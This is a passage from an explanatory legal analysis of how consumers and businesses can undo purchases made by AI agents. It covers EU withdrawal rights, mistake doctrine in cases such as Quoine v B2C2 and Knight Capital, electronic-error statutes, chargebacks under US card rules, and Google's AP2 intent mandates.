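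The button shortens *a*, the time it takes to act. It should help most with services and subscriptions, where the buyer only has to send a message. Buyers who have received goods must still send them back, and the time it takes to act was seldom their main obstacle. The button applies only where the right to cancel already exists, so it won't appear beside a hotel booking for fixed dates.

Sellers have a strong reason to comply. If the button is missing or badly designed, the 14-day withdrawal period doesn't start, and the buyer can get up to 12 months longer to withdraw (Crowell & Moring, *From Checkout To Opt-Out*, 2026). Sellers also can't make withdrawing more burdensome than buying (De Smedt, *New EU Rules On Withdrawing From Online Contracts*, 2026).

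It's too early to judge whether people withdraw more often. Crowell & Moring mention early enforcement in France and Germany, but they wrote two days before the duty began, when Belgium hadn't yet passed its national law. Germany's experience with a similar button suggests compliance will be patchy. German sites have had to offer a button for ending subscriptions since July 2022, and consumer groups soon found many sites where it was missing or badly labelled.

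### When an AI agent does the buying

A consumer who buys through an AI agent should have the same right to withdraw as any other consumer, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would confirm that consumers keep all their rights when they use an agent. The cooling-off period also works fairly well for goods, because it starts when the parcel arrives, which is usually when a person sees what the agent bought.

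Services are riskier because the 14-day withdrawal period starts when the agent agrees to the contract. Suppose an agent signs its principal up for a year of language lessons. A principal who reads a weekly summary of the agent's purchases will have at least half the period left, but one who relies on a monthly card statement may find out after it has ended. The seller might have sent a clear notice of the right to withdraw to the agent, which filed it without passing it on. It is unsettled whether that counts as telling the consumer. A court might well say that it does, because the seller used the channel the consumer had chosen and couldn't see whether the agent passed the notice on.

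An agent buying a download can lose its principal's right to withdraw within seconds. EU law lets consumers give up this right, usually by ticking a box, in return for immediate access to digital content. An agent trying to complete a checkout will tend to tick any box required to proceed. A sensible agent would leave this one unticked unless its principal needed the file at once. The American home-loan rule handles this problem better because it requires a signed personal statement to waive the right.

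The design of the withdrawal button doesn't seem to stop an agent from pressing it. The form requires only details that the agent already has, and Hogan Lovells report that German sellers generally can't demand a login. It would be odd if an agent's click could bind the consumer to a purchase but not cancel it. A shop that accepted orders from software but required a human to withdraw would arguably make withdrawal more burdensome than buying. The law is less clear about where the button should appear when an agent orders through a direct link between two programs and nobody opens the shop's website.

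The second step, confirmation, offers little protection against an agent that has wrongly decided to withdraw, because the agent will confirm straight away. If the shop has since sold out or raised its price, the principal may be unable to buy the item again on the same terms.

An agent could also use the right to make a purchase effectively provisional. It would buy, ask its principal to confirm, and withdraw on day 13 if it heard nothing. This would work well for a subscription that hasn't started. If the service has begun at the buyer's request, the buyer may have to pay for the part already supplied, and if the purchase is goods, someone still has to post them back.

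### Ordering ten to keep one

The effort of shopping limits how much people order and send back. Few people would buy ten jackets from ten shops to compare them at home, but an agent could place the orders in a minute.

In the earlier example, the shop makes €40 on a jacket that the customer keeps and loses €15 on one that comes back. If customers return three out of ten, the shop earns €235 on ten orders, before its other costs. If agents return nine out of ten, it loses €95. The profit on one kept jacket covers the loss on two returns, but not three. The shop also can't sell the nine returned jackets while they are with customers or in the post.

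An agent could also exploit price changes. Say it buys a television for €800 and the price falls to €700 on day ten. It can withdraw and order again, saving its principal €100 less the return postage. The buyer in effect has a free option, because he benefits if the price falls and loses nothing if it rises. Partly to prevent this kind of speculation, EU law excludes products whose price follows the financial markets, such as gold, from the right of withdrawal. The exclusion does not cover televisions.

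Withdrawing from a purchase to get a lower price is probably legal. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a man who had asked an online shop to match an offer about €33 cheaper for his mattresses. When the shop refused, he withdrew, and the court held that he was entitled to. His bargaining motive didn't matter because a buyer needs no reason to withdraw, though the court left room for exceptions such as a buyer who acts out of malice. An agent that checks prices every hour for thousands of principals would be doing the same thing far more often.

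Shops can legally respond by charging for return postage, and many now do. At €5 a parcel, returning nine jackets costs the buyer €45, enough to make most people tell their agent to choose more carefully. Shops may also raise their prices, refuse customers who return nearly everything, or block agents altogether. Blocking all agents would hurt principals whose agents rarely return anything. Chan and colleagues' worry about merchants and unpredictable rollbacks also applies here, because a change in one popular agent's ordering habits could double a shop's returns overnight.

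### Why businesses don't get the right

All three rules protect only consumers, so they don't cover a company that buys through an AI agent. The FTC rule applies to goods and services for personal, family or household use. The EU right belongs to people acting outside their trade, and Crowell & Moring note that sellers who deal only with other businesses don't need the button. If a company's agent orders 400 office chairs instead of 40, these rules give the company no right to withdraw.

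Lawmakers assumed that businesses could look after themselves. Businesses often can when facing a pushy salesman, but the assumption fits purchases by agents less well. The company's manager hasn't seen the chairs either, and may not know about the order until they're delivered. A two-person firm may also have no more power than a householder to change a supplier's terms.

Suppliers plan production and staffing around business orders, and a general right to cancel would make those orders much less dependable. Large buyers can negotiate a cancellation period and pay for it. A small firm can tell its agent to use only suppliers that accept returns, or to ask before spending more than a set amount. A firm that did neither would have to persuade the supplier to take back 360 chairs, or argue that the contract rested on a mistake.

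## Cancelling for mistake: when software made the error

A company whose agent ordered 400 office chairs instead of 40 can still try to have the contract set aside because of the mistake, a remedy called *rescission*. If it succeeds, each side returns what it received, in this case the chairs and the money. Rescission is open to businesses as well as consumers and has no fixed deadline. But the company has to prove much more than a change of mind, and most of that concerns what people knew.

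### Who was mistaken, and what the other side knew

Cases are easier when both sides made the same mistake. In 1887 Michigan's highest court held that a breeder could back out of selling a cow for about $80 if both sides had believed she was barren. She was pregnant and worth at least $750. American courts now allow cancellation if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and materially affected the exchange, unless the party seeking to cancel had taken on the risk of being wrong.

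An agent's error is usually one-sided, because a supplier that accepts a mistaken order for 400 chairs does mean to sell 400 chairs. In the United States, the buyer then also has to show that the supplier caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

Singapore's rules, which resemble England's, are stricter. Under the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Equity, a more flexible body of rules meant to prevent unfair results, also covers cases where the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken side cancels it.

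In an earlier Singapore case, a shopping website priced a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66 in January 2003, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court applied the rule and held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was an error.

The mistake generally has to concern a term of the contract, not just a reason for making it. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought oats that he thought were old, but they were new. The sale would stand even if the farmer knew about the trainer's mistake, and would fail only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats. In a 2008 case, a company settled a claim for shipping delays after getting the date of unloading wrong by 11 days. The settlement was binding even though the other side had noticed the error and kept quiet.

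The traveller in the basement room would lose under these rules. Quiet was a reason for booking, but the hotel neither promised it nor knew the traveller wanted it. The company with the chairs has a slightly better case, because quantity is a term of the contract. It would still have to show that the supplier knew, or should have known, that 400 was wrong. A supplier who sells the company 40 chairs every year might well have suspected a mistake, but one dealing with a new customer would have no reason to.

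The test is harder to apply if the supplier's software accepted the order and no staff saw it. Nobody at the supplier could have noticed that the order was odd, and the company's staff had no belief about 400 chairs either. Taken literally, a rule about knowledge would mean that a business could never lose a contract for mistake if it sold through a program.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

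Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. Its chief technical officer estimated that its software placed about 98% of the standing offers to buy and sell on the exchange. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in that software, which could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new offers. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the old ones.

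Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. On 19 April the exchange's software valued their positions using the few offers left, calculated that they might not be able to repay, and bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller, a trading firm called B2C2, was asking 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2's price was a fallback. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that based its quotes on the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software would have stopped if there were no orders, so he gave it a "deep price" to use instead. He first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin, then 10.

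B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The two customers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. The next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back.

B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. A risk notice on Quoine's website said that Quoine might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice wasn't part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that its customers' mistake invalidated the trades.

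Four of the five appeal judges rejected this. They held there had been no mistake about a term, because both programs had worked as intended and produced the price the customers paid. The customers had instead mistakenly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down, which was an assumption about the circumstances, like the trainer's belief about the oats.

The majority also considered whose knowledge would matter if there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so the judges looked at the person who had decided what the output would be. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the deep price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trade, would count too, so a programmer who discovers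 a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having written it innocently.

Boonen hadn't done this. He thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was unlikely, had never considered the customers who traded with borrowed money, and chose the price mainly to protect B2C2. His email showed only what he knew after the trades. The majority thought that, if anything, a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake would have reacted differently.

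Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the mistake didn't concern a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. In his view, the majority's approach required Boonen to have either foreseen these particular trades or known that every possible trade at that price would be a mistake. Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, a question Boonen had already answered in his own email. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious breakdown.

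His conditions were that cancelling must not hurt the other side or anyone who has since acquired rights in good faith. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine took it back, but nobody argued that this should prevent the cancellation.

The majority's best argument is that the parties chose to trade by program and didn't bargain for a right to review the results. That is reasonable for professional traders, but it makes the defence very hard to use, because a programmer who gives little thought to why anyone would pay an absurd price is safer than one who thinks it through. Mance's test seems better for an error this large. It would do little for an agent that pays 20% too much for a hotel room, because a reasonable hotelier who saw the booking wouldn't recognise it as a mistake.

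The majority's test also depends on the programs being deterministic. An AI agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and its developer doesn't know about the deal. A court might look instead at the principal's instructions, at what the principal learned while the agent was running, or even at the agent's own records. If a supplier's agent writes "the buyer has probably added a zero" in its log and accepts the order anyway, it would be strange to treat the supplier as unaware of the mistake, even though nobody there has read the log. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

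### Three sets of rules for electronic errors

Lawmakers have written special rules for mistakes in electronic contracts, but they wrote the older ones for cases where a person makes the mistake while dealing with a machine. The main American example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer.

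Suppose a man orders light bulbs from a website and types 100 instead of 10. Section 10(2) of the Act lets him cancel if the website gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When he learns of it, he must promptly tell the seller that he didn't intend the order, and take reasonable steps to return the bulbs, or destroy them if the seller tells him to. He can't cancel if he has used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

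These duties begin when he learns of the error, so his right doesn't expire because he was slow to notice it. In that respect, the right is better than a fixed undo window. But a confirmation page is enough to defeat the right, and most online shops now have one.

The UN's Electronic Communications Convention (2005) covers contracts between businesses in different countries. Article 14 similarly lets a person who makes an "input error", such as a typing slip, withdraw the part of the message that contains it. It expressly gives the same right to whoever that person was acting for, so a company could rely on it if a clerk typed the wrong number.

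Neither rule helps a buyer whose own AI agent made the error. The Convention applies only when a natural person makes the error in a message exchanged with the other side's system. If the manager mistypes "400" when instructing the company's own agent, the Convention doesn't apply because the error wasn't in a message to the seller's system. The official comments on the American Act similarly limit section 10(2) to human error and leave a program's errors mostly to the ordinary law of mistake. They also treat the program as its user's tool, so its orders count as the user's own acts.

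*Nevada Revised Statutes 719.270* covers an error "made in dealing with" the other side's electronic agent and omits the model text's requirement that the individual made the error. A Nevada consumer could therefore argue that it covers a mistake by her AI agent. The argument wouldn't help a company, because the right still belongs to a natural person. It would also fail at any shop with a confirmation page, since the agent had an opportunity to correct the order even if it clicked straight through.

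Section 10(1) of the American Act may be more useful, and it covers machine errors as well as human ones. If two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. The chair company and its supplier could agree that each will query any order more than three times the usual size. If the company did its part but the supplier's software skipped the check, the company could cancel the order. But both sides have to agree on the procedure beforehand, and few small buyers have that kind of relationship with a supplier.

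The UN's trade law commission addressed errors by software directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. Under Article 7, what an automated system does normally counts as the act of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. Article 8 then provides an exception. The other side can't rely on the action if

1. the user could not reasonably have expected it, and
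2. the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Under the commission's guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), an action is unexpected in this sense if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. Article 8 is aimed mainly at AI systems whose output is hard to predict, but it also covers programming faults and interference by outsiders. Countries that adopt the law can leave the article out, because some negotiators thought existing contract law was enough.

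| | US Act, section 10(2) | UN Convention, Article 14 | Model Law, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the error | An individual | A natural person, including one acting for a company | An automated system |
| What the mistaken side must show about the other | Its software gave no chance to correct the error | Its software gave no chance to correct the error | It knew or should have known that the action was unexpected |
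| Can the parties agree to exclude it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover a buyer's own AI agent? | Generally not | No | Yes |

Article 8 would still not help the traveller, because the hotel had no reason to think anyone was surprised. The first condition could also become harder to meet, because as more people learn that AI agents misread instructions, it gets easier to argue that a principal should have expected a misreading.

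It would not clearly have settled *Quoine* either. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. But whether B2C2 "could reasonably be expected to have known" depends on which reasonable trader the court imagines: one looking at the trades, or one who, like Boonen, had left them to a program. UNCITRAL's guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation", which could mean either. The commission considered a general rule for working out what a person knows when a machine acts, but decided to leave the question to judges.

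### Cancelling trades by price

Stock exchanges use a price test to decide which trades they can cancel, so nobody has to prove what anyone knew or was thinking. Their members agree in advance that the exchange may cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, which essentially means one too far from a *reference price*, usually the last price before it. A firm that wants a trade cancelled normally has to ask within 30 minutes, so there is a real but very short window for undoing it.

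American exchanges had such rules on 6 May 2010, the day of the "Flash Crash", but no fixed threshold for a crisis of that size. That afternoon share prices, already down, fell about another 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. As ordinary buyers and sellers withdrew, some orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that trading firms had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for a cent, while some other shares sold for about $100,000.

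After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the share's 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. B2C2's deep price was much like a stub quote, and if Quoine had included a similar rule in its contract, it would almost certainly have won.

The 60% cutoff was easy to apply but hard on sellers whose losses fell just short of it. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold for $17 lost $23. Cancelling could also hurt buyers. A trader who bought a share at $15 and resold it at $35 during the recovery would expect a $20 profit. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase, the trader would have sold a share they didn't own and might have to pay $39 to replace it. Traders who fear this have less reason to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

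The exchanges chose the cancellation threshold only after the crash, so nobody could have known during it which trades would stand. In September 2010 regulators approved fixed thresholds. When an error affected fewer than five stocks, a trade could be cancelled if its price was at least 3%, 5% or 10% away from the reference price, with the widest margin for the lowest-priced stocks. The threshold was 10% for five to 19 stocks and 30% for 20 or more. Regulators also banned stub quotes, and since 2013 price bands have prevented most extreme trades.

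### Knight Capital: the wrong quantity at a normal price

Less than two years later, Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, made mistaken trades that the thresholds did not cover. Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. The old program split a customer's order into small pieces and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough, but Knight had since moved the part that kept count, so it did not stop.

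When the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight received 212 customer orders with that setting. The eighth server kept sending out pieces of them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those run the old program too. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

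The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30%. One of them, Wizzard Software, had gone from about $3.50 to more than $14. Knight had to close its other positions at whatever price it could get, and lost more than $460 million. The firm survived only because outside investors put in $400 million a few days later.

Knight's error was far more obviously an error than many of the trades that exchanges cancelled in 2010, but the mistake was in the quantity traded. The loss came to only about 7% of the unwanted positions, so most of the individual trades were at fairly ordinary prices. A pension fund that sold Knight 100 shares at $50.20, when the last price was $50, had no reason to suspect a mistake. Under the law of mistake, as under the exchange's decision, the sale would have stood, because the fund neither knew nor should have known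 that Knight didn't want the shares. The trades took three days to settle, but that delay gave Knight no right to cancel them.

The rules also made trades harder to cancel as the error spread to more stocks. According to the SEC's later findings, the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. If the fault had affected only three or four stocks, a move of that size would have been enough to cancel many of the trades. Because it affected more than 20, the threshold was 30%. The higher threshold makes sense because a price that moves along with hundreds of others may reflect real news, and many more people will have relied on it. But it gives firms less relief from the errors that spread most widely.

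An AI agent's mistakes will usually look more like Knight's than like the Flash Crash. The 400 chairs and the basement room were both at list price. Only the buyer knows how much it wanted, so it can catch this kind of error by limiting its agent's total orders. Knight had no such limit that could stop its servers, and the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

### Money paid by mistake

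Someone who sends money by mistake without owing it can get legal relief more easily. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it repaid the whole loan, sending almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment with only one box ticked in the bank's software, when three were needed to keep the principal in an internal account.

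Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. Anyone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it, but New York law has an exception for a creditor who gets what it is owed without notice of the mistake. In 2021 a judge applied that exception because the lenders had received what Revlon owed them, to the cent, and had believed that a bank like Citibank couldn't make such an error.

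An appeals court reversed the result in September 2022. It held that the exception covers only debts that are already due, and Revlon didn't have to repay this loan until 2023. The lenders also had enough warning signs to make a prudent investor ask questions. Revlon was short of money and had sent no notice that it would repay early. Revlon had gone bankrupt that June, so without the reversal Citibank could have been left trying to collect from a bankrupt company.

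What the other side should have known also matters in contract cases, but a party needs a reason to escape a contract, whereas the recipient of a mistaken payment needs a reason to keep it. In *Quoine* the Singapore Court of Appeal refused to treat B2C2's gain as unjust because the bitcoin had arrived under valid contracts. Many disputes about AI agents will depend on the same distinction. If an agent pays $40,000 on a $4,000 invoice, its principal can usually recover the extra $36,000. If it orders ten times the intended quantity and correctly pays the $40,000 bill, the principal first has to get the contract cancelled.

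Cryptocurrency sent by mistake can also be recoverable. The company Copytrack meant to send an investor its own tokens but sent far more valuable ether, which the investor passed on to others. In 2018 a court in British Columbia allowed Copytrack to trace and recover the ether. Nik Pash might have a similar claim to most of the tokens that his agent gave away by mistake, but he would still have to identify the recipient and find a court with power over that person.

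## Chargebacks: the card network takes the money back

A buyer with no right to cancel a contract may still recover the money by complaining to the bank that issued the card. In a *chargeback*, that bank takes the payment back from the merchant through the card network, without going to court or needing the merchant's consent. Buyers can start one weeks after a purchase, by which time they have usually seen what they bought. But they need a recognised reason, and disliking an agent's choice does not qualify.

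### A parcel that never arrives

Suppose a shopper uses a credit card to buy $180 running shoes from an online shop, and the shoes never arrive. The dispute also involves two banks. The *issuer* provides the shopper's card, and the *acquirer* collects card payments for the shop. A card network such as Visa moves money between the two banks and sets the rules for disputes.

The shopper complains to her issuer. Visa's and Mastercard's rules usually allow about 120 days for this, and for missing goods the period generally starts on the expected delivery date. The issuer often provisionally credits her account with $180 of its own money.

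The issuer then files the chargeback with a reason code. The network moves $180 from the acquirer to the issuer, and the acquirer takes that amount from the shop, plus a fee of, say, $20. The shop can accept the loss or reply with evidence. Visa gives the acquirer 30 days to respond and Mastercard gives it 45, but the shop has less time because its acquirer needs some of those days.

If the shop sends the courier's photograph of the parcel on the shopper's doorstep, the $180 goes back to the shop, and the issuer has to decide whether to take back her credit or continue the dispute. If the photograph shows someone else's door, the issuer can reject the evidence, and the banks get another chance to settle. If they don't, either bank can ask the network to arbitrate. The network decides from the documents and charges the loser several hundred dollars, so banks seldom take a $180 dispute that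 far.

| Stage | Who is out of pocket | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes don't arrive | Shopper | She has about 120 days to complain |
| Provisional credit | Issuer | It files the chargeback |
| Chargeback | Shop, which also pays a fee | The acquirer has 30 or 45 days to reply |
| The shop sends evidence | Issuer, or the shopper if it takes back her credit | The issuer can reject the evidence |
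| Arbitration | The loser, who also pays the network's fee | The network's decision ends the dispute |

If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer has to cover the $180, so a chargeback can succeed where a right to a refund from the seller would be worthless. Acquirers protect themselves by holding back some of the money they owe businesses that take payment long before they deliver, such as airlines.

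### Legal rights and network rules

Visa and Mastercard write their own dispute rules. American cardholders have separate legal rights under the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which a federal rule called Regulation Z implements for credit cards.

The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives the shopper 60 days to complain in writing, starting when the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. She doesn't have to contact the shop first. The issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two full billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, she doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report her as late for withholding it.

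After that deadline, the issuer can't take back a credit even if it gets proof that the shoes arrived. A dispute between the banks can take longer than 90 days, so an issuer that waits for the network's decision may have to absorb the loss.

Under Regulation Z, a charge is a billing error if the buyer didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, which includes sending the wrong item or quantity or delivering late. Poor quality in goods the buyer accepted isn't a billing error. If the soles come off her shoes after a month, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* instead lets her raise with the card issuer any contract claim she has against the shop.

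Before using that right, she must try to settle with the shop. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her home. Where an online purchase counts as taking place depends on state law. She can withhold only what she still owes for the shoes, so she may lose the right if she pays her card bill promptly.

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which gives less help with bad purchases. The errors listed in the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* include unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and bookkeeping mistakes, but not missing or disappointing goods. *Disputed Territory* (2020), from the credit union trade association NAFCU, also notes this difference.

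Regulation E protects the customer's cash better for the errors it covers, since a debit payment has already left her account. The bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases from merchants, but it must then normally credit her account while she waits. If it finds no error, it can take the credit back.

A debit card customer whose shoes never arrive can ask for a chargeback, because the network rules cover debit cards too. But those rules are contracts between networks, banks and merchants, so she generally can't enforce them herself. A business paying by credit card is in a similar position, because Regulation Z's billing-error rights belong to consumers.

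### Why the merchant usually pays

Making the shop pay gives it a reason to choose a reliable courier, describe its products accurately and check for stolen cards, none of which the shopper can do for it. The issuer wants customers to feel safe using its card and has little reason to fight them over $180.

Losing a dispute costs the shop more than its profit on the sale. If the shop paid $100 for the shoes, it makes $80 on a successful sale. If it loses the chargeback, it loses the shoes and the $20 fee, a total of $120, so it needs one and a half successful sales to recover. Even if it wins, it may not get the fee back, and someone has spent an hour collecting evidence.

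The networks also penalise merchants with too many disputes. In the United States, since April 2026, Visa has applied its penalty when a merchant's disputes and fraud reports together total at least 1,500 in a month and reach 1.5% of its online and phone payments. A shop with 100,000 such payments a month would meet both conditions at 1,500 disputes and reports. Visa then charges the acquirer $8 for each dispute or report, and the acquirer usually passes the charge on to the merchant. Mastercard has a similar programme.

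The more serious threat is that the acquirer drops the merchant. Mastercard keeps a list of dropped merchants, and a shop listed for excessive chargebacks can find it very hard to accept cards anywhere for five years. The list stops dishonest shops from simply moving to another bank, but it may also lead honest shops to refund doubtful claims to keep their chargebacks down.

The threshold is the same whether the shop or the shopping agent is at fault. If a popular AI agent keeps choosing shoes that people dislike, and its users dispute the charges, the shop's dispute rate rises just as it would if the shop sold fakes. Shops could reasonably respond by blocking agents, and *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, expects some to do so.

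### How many claims are false?

Many cardholders dispute purchases they made. The industry calls this "friendly fraud", a term that groups people who lie with people who forgot a subscription or don't recognise the shop's legal name on their statement. A parent may also honestly deny a purchase their child made.

Estimates of the number of disputes and the share that are false vary widely, and most come from firms with a commercial interest. Mastercard and its subsidiary Ethoca, which sells tools for preventing disputes, forecast that disputes worldwide will rise from nearly 261 million in 2025 to 324 million in 2028 (cited by Musat, 2026, in the trade publication The Paypers). Visa, which owns a competing service called Verifi, has said that false claims might account for up to three-quarters of chargebacks.

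Chargebacks911, which fights disputes for merchants, has reported that merchants win about 45% of the disputes they contest. That rate doesn't measure how many claims are false, because merchants choose which disputes to contest and presumably pick the ones where they have good evidence. A merchant that contests half its disputes and wins 45% of those would recover the money in 22.5% of all its disputes. Some of the others will be false claims that the merchant couldn't disprove or didn't think worth contesting.

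Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City studied American card payments from 2013 and 2014 and found fewer than two chargebacks for every 10,000 payments. Merchants bore most of the losses. This suggests that chargebacks undo only a tiny share of purchases, though the data predate much of today's online shopping, where disputes are more common.

AI agents will probably increase both mistaken and dishonest chargeback claims. A shopper may not recognise a charge because her agent chose a shop she has never heard of. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, points out that merchants also lose evidence such as the customer's typing pattern, device and location when an agent places the order. Visa lets merchants defeat some fraud claims by matching the device or internet address to the cardholder's earlier purchases, but an order from an agent running in a data centre may match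 neither.

### Bank transfers: Britain makes the banks pay

A buyer who pays by bank transfer has no chargeback. If a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, the payment counts as authorised, and for years British victims got their money back only if their bank had joined a voluntary scheme or chose to refund them.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 a claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it split the cost equally. They normally have five business days to pay, though they can pause the deadline to gather information. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, except where the customer was vulnerable.

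Charging the receiving bank is a good idea because that bank opened the fraudster's account and is best placed to close it. Chargebacks are supposed to put the same pressure on merchants, but a fraudster who disappears with the money escapes it, so someone else has to cover the loss.

In the first nine months of the scheme, banks returned about 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023 they had returned roughly two-thirds, though that figure doesn't cover exactly the same cases. It's less clear whether the scheme has reduced fraud. The banking association UK Finance reports that cases fell 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million.

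The scheme covers deception but not ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, so a traveller whose agent pays for the basement room by bank transfer gets nothing from it. It's also unclear whether the scheme would cover a fake hotel that fooled only the agent, because the rules were written for cases where a fraudster deceives the customer.

### "Buy the best running shoes"

Now suppose the shopper gives an AI agent her credit card details and asks it to buy "the best running shoes". It buys a $180 pair with excellent reviews. They arrive on time and in her size, but they are thickly cushioned trail shoes and she runs on roads. She dislikes them and wants her money back. Two lawyers, Tricia Wagner and Amy Mushahwar, use a similar example in an article on Mondaq to ask whether such a purchase was authorised.

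She could claim that the purchase was *unauthorised*, which would limit her liability to $50. Under Regulation Z, a purchase is unauthorised if someone used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. But she told the agent to buy shoes, and a well-reviewed pair is a reasonable reading of "best", so a court would probably find that the purchase was within the agent's actual authority.

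Suppose she had also set a limit of $150 and the agent exceeded it. She would probably still have to pay. The official comments in the CFPB rules cover a cardholder who lets a family member or co-worker use the card. If that person exceeds the authority given, the cardholder is liable unless she has already told the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

For debit cards, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* likewise makes the consumer "fully liable". The bank can't see a customer's private instructions to her agent, so if she stops trusting the agent, she should tell the bank as well as delete the app.

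A shopper probably can't win by arguing that these comments concern a "person" and software isn't one. The company that runs the agent is a legal person, and if the shopper runs the program on her own computer, the bank can say that she made the payment herself. Goodwin considers the matter largely settled between a user and her bank, whether she gives her credentials to a human or an AI.

Her other option is to claim that the goods were *not as described* or *not delivered as agreed*. But the shoes match both the shop's description and the agent's order. She would win if the agent had ordered road shoes and the shop had sent trail shoes. Here, the order didn't match what she had in mind, which the shop never knew.

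Regulation Z also covers goods that the consumer or her designee did not accept. She could refuse the parcel, but the official example involves goods that didn't comply with the contract, and hers did. The agent might even count as her designee and accept a download within a second, though no court appears to have decided this.

If she only regrets buying the shoes, she has no ground for a chargeback, but she can use the shop's returns policy, or the 14-day right of withdrawal if EU law applies. If the shop promises refunds on returned shoes and then refuses to pay, she does have a ground, because the shop has broken its own terms.

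| What went wrong | US credit card | US debit card |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the shoes | No ground for a dispute | No ground for a dispute |
| The agent exceeded her $150 limit | She is probably liable | She is liable unless she had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| The shop sent the wrong shoes | Regulation Z and network rules cover it | Only network rules cover it |
| A thief stole the card details from the agent | She owes at most $50 | Her liability depends on how soon she tells the bank |

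Shoppers don't always choose the honest category for a dispute. Goodwin warns of "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". A shopper who dislikes what the agent bought has a reason to claim she never accepted it, and if the issuer believes her, the shop pays even though it sent exactly what the agent ordered. The law as written is fairly strict with shoppers, but a false $180 claim may well succeed because nobody thinks it worth contesting.

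The chargeback thus remains available after many other undo windows have closed. The traveller who discovers on arrival, three weeks after booking, that the room is in the basement is still within the deadline to dispute the charge. But the traveller has no grounds for a dispute, because the hotel supplied the room it had sold.

### Writing down what the agent may buy

Payment companies have responded with *intent records*, signed records made before a purchase of what the principal told an AI agent it may buy. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the version in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, such as a price limit or a requirement that the ticket be refundable. A Cart Mandate then records the specific purchase, which either the user approves or the agent makes within those limits.

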